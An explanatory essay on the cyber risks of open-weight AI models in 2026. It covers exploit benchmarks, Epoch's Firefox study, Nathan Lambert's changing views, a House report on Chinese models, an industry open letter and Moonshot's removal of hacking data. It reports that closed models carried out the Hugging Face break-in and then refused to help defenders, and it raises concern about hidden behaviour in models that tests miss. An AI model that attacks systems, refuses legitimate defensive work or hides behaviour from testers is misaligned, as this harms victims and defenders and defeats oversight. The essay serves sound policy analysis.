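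OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts his warning with July test results from the American and British governments. Their testers found that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

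That reassurance did not last long, because K3 lacked GLM-5.3's training. In September, Anthropic judged GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. In October, Epoch AI published a study of what this could mean for ordinary software. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's public code before the update reaches users. In the study, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

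Building an attack used to take skill, which gave users some protection during that wait for an update. A model that does the work cheaply makes slow updates more dangerous. The remedy is to update faster, which is easier for a browser that updates itself than for a hospital with old equipment. Epoch's study shows what the model can do when researchers use it, but not how often criminals use it or how many victims they could lure to a malicious website. Lambert notes that an attacker would still have to lure them there.

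The House chairmen cite a series of attacks in late September and early October, when someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, running on a DeepSeek model. This is better evidence of misuse than any benchmark, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed or whether the attacker could have succeeded with a different model.

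### Lambert's second thoughts

Lambert took the danger seriously before GLM-5.2 appeared. In April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called it a more nuanced case than earlier alarms about open models, which rested on more hypothetical risks.

By 6 October he was more confident. In *The Cyber Risk Discourse is Broken*, he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought break-ins would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends. His evidence was that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and he saw little sign that much had changed.

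Software makers then disclosed a rush of critical flaws in widely used programs, and people began talking about "Black October". On 30 October Lambert reconsidered his claim. He largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and stressed that he was not a security expert. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software, and that he should have given more credit to AI safety researchers who had discussed this reasonably. He still thought some predictions were exaggerated, including a podcast host's prediction of "an actual disaster". He found it more reasonable that Mowshowitz had warned in April of "chaos" if attackers had Mythos, but wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to people running large digital products.

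His October argument has a weakness that he doesn't address in those passages. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected security partners in April, and GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August. Defenders had almost five months to use a comparable model to look for flaws before attackers could download one. If little happened in September, the head start may be why, and an open Mythos in April would have removed it. A quiet month is also weak evidence because victims may take longer than a month to notice a break-in.

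Black October is ambiguous for a similar reason. Somebody found and reported each disclosed flaw, often so that others could fix it, and Lambert took the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures show that AI is finding many more flaws, but not whether attackers or defenders are ahead, or whether open models account for the increase.

### The case for limits

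The House chairmen's report compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying because the equipment was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI will be harder to remove, since a company can download a model, adapt it and build it into a product under another name. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal.

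Their report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several:

- Congress and the government should support an American open-weight programme.
- Companies should keep a record of the AI models inside their products.
- Federal contractors should not use Chinese models in government work, and operators of critical infrastructure should not use them for sensitive functions.
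- The government should test Chinese models systematically.

The Huawei comparison works best for models that companies have built deeply into their products. It works less well for other models, including most of those at DoorDash, because replacing a model can be much easier than replacing equipment on a radio mast.

These measures would reduce American dependence on Chinese companies and the risk of hidden behaviour. They would do very little about criminals, who are unaffected by federal contracting rules. To keep a dangerous model away from attackers, a government has to act before anyone publishes the weights, and Z.ai is outside American jurisdiction. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the chain.

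SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities at all. Papadatos told TechCrunch that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Anthropic takes a similar position. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the company supports open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", though the industry expects open models in general to have them soon.

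### The case against limits

A large group of companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DoorDash and Lambert's Interconnects AI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can easily trace or reverse a modified copy. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength that they can run and adapt themselves. They add that if everyone relies on a few closed models, a failure in one could do great damage.

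In the Hugging Face break-in, closed models carried out the attack and then refused to help the defenders, which supports both of the signers' claims. But many signers profit from open models by selling chips, hosting or software, and they wrote the letter three weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. OpenAI signed it in July, and Brockman issued his warning in August.

The letter is about American leadership and never mentions China. Its signers and the House chairmen both want the United States to build strong open models, but they could still disagree about whether an American developer should publish a model with the hacking skills of GLM-5.3.

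The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) goes further in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, arguing that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips and can check their software before they release it. He adds that better tools change less for skilled attackers, who could already get into almost any organisation, and notes that AI has been able to help with scams for years without transforming crime. On this view, restrictions on closed models would mostly hurt defenders, because attackers prefer open models that nobody monitors.

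Saxe and Papadatos disagree mainly about speed. Saxe is probably right about large technology companies, which have the staff and computing power to scan their own code. Papadatos has the stronger argument about organisations that update slowly, and the Firefox study suggests that slow updates are becoming riskier. A policy that gives defenders a head start would help both groups, but it requires the developer of a new model to wait before releasing it.

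### Removing the skill instead of adding a refusal

In October, Moonshot tried a different approach and removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous Kimi's 33%.

The removal more than halved the model's odds of success, from about 9.5:1 to 4.3:1, but they were still almost nine times the older model's odds of about 0.5:1. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than deleting a refusal, but someone with the weights and suitable material could train the model further. The method seems useful for slowing less skilled attackers but insufficient against determined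 ones.

### The rules in December 2026

American companies can still use GLM-5.2. Z.ai is on the Entity List, which restricts what they can sell to it but has not stopped them from running its free weights. The House chairmen's recommendations have no legal force.

In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The White House also introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models. When The Next Web described it, the framework reportedly did not yet cover open models, whose release nobody can reverse.

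Graham Webster of Stanford told TechCrunch that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on hacking or biological weapons. Those rules could change, since the House chairmen write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did so, the supply of strong Chinese open models could end without any American ban.

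The DeepSeek order comes closest to the decision Lambert foresaw in June, but it names one developer and protects the government's own computers, whereas he had imagined the government judging a model unsafe for everyone.
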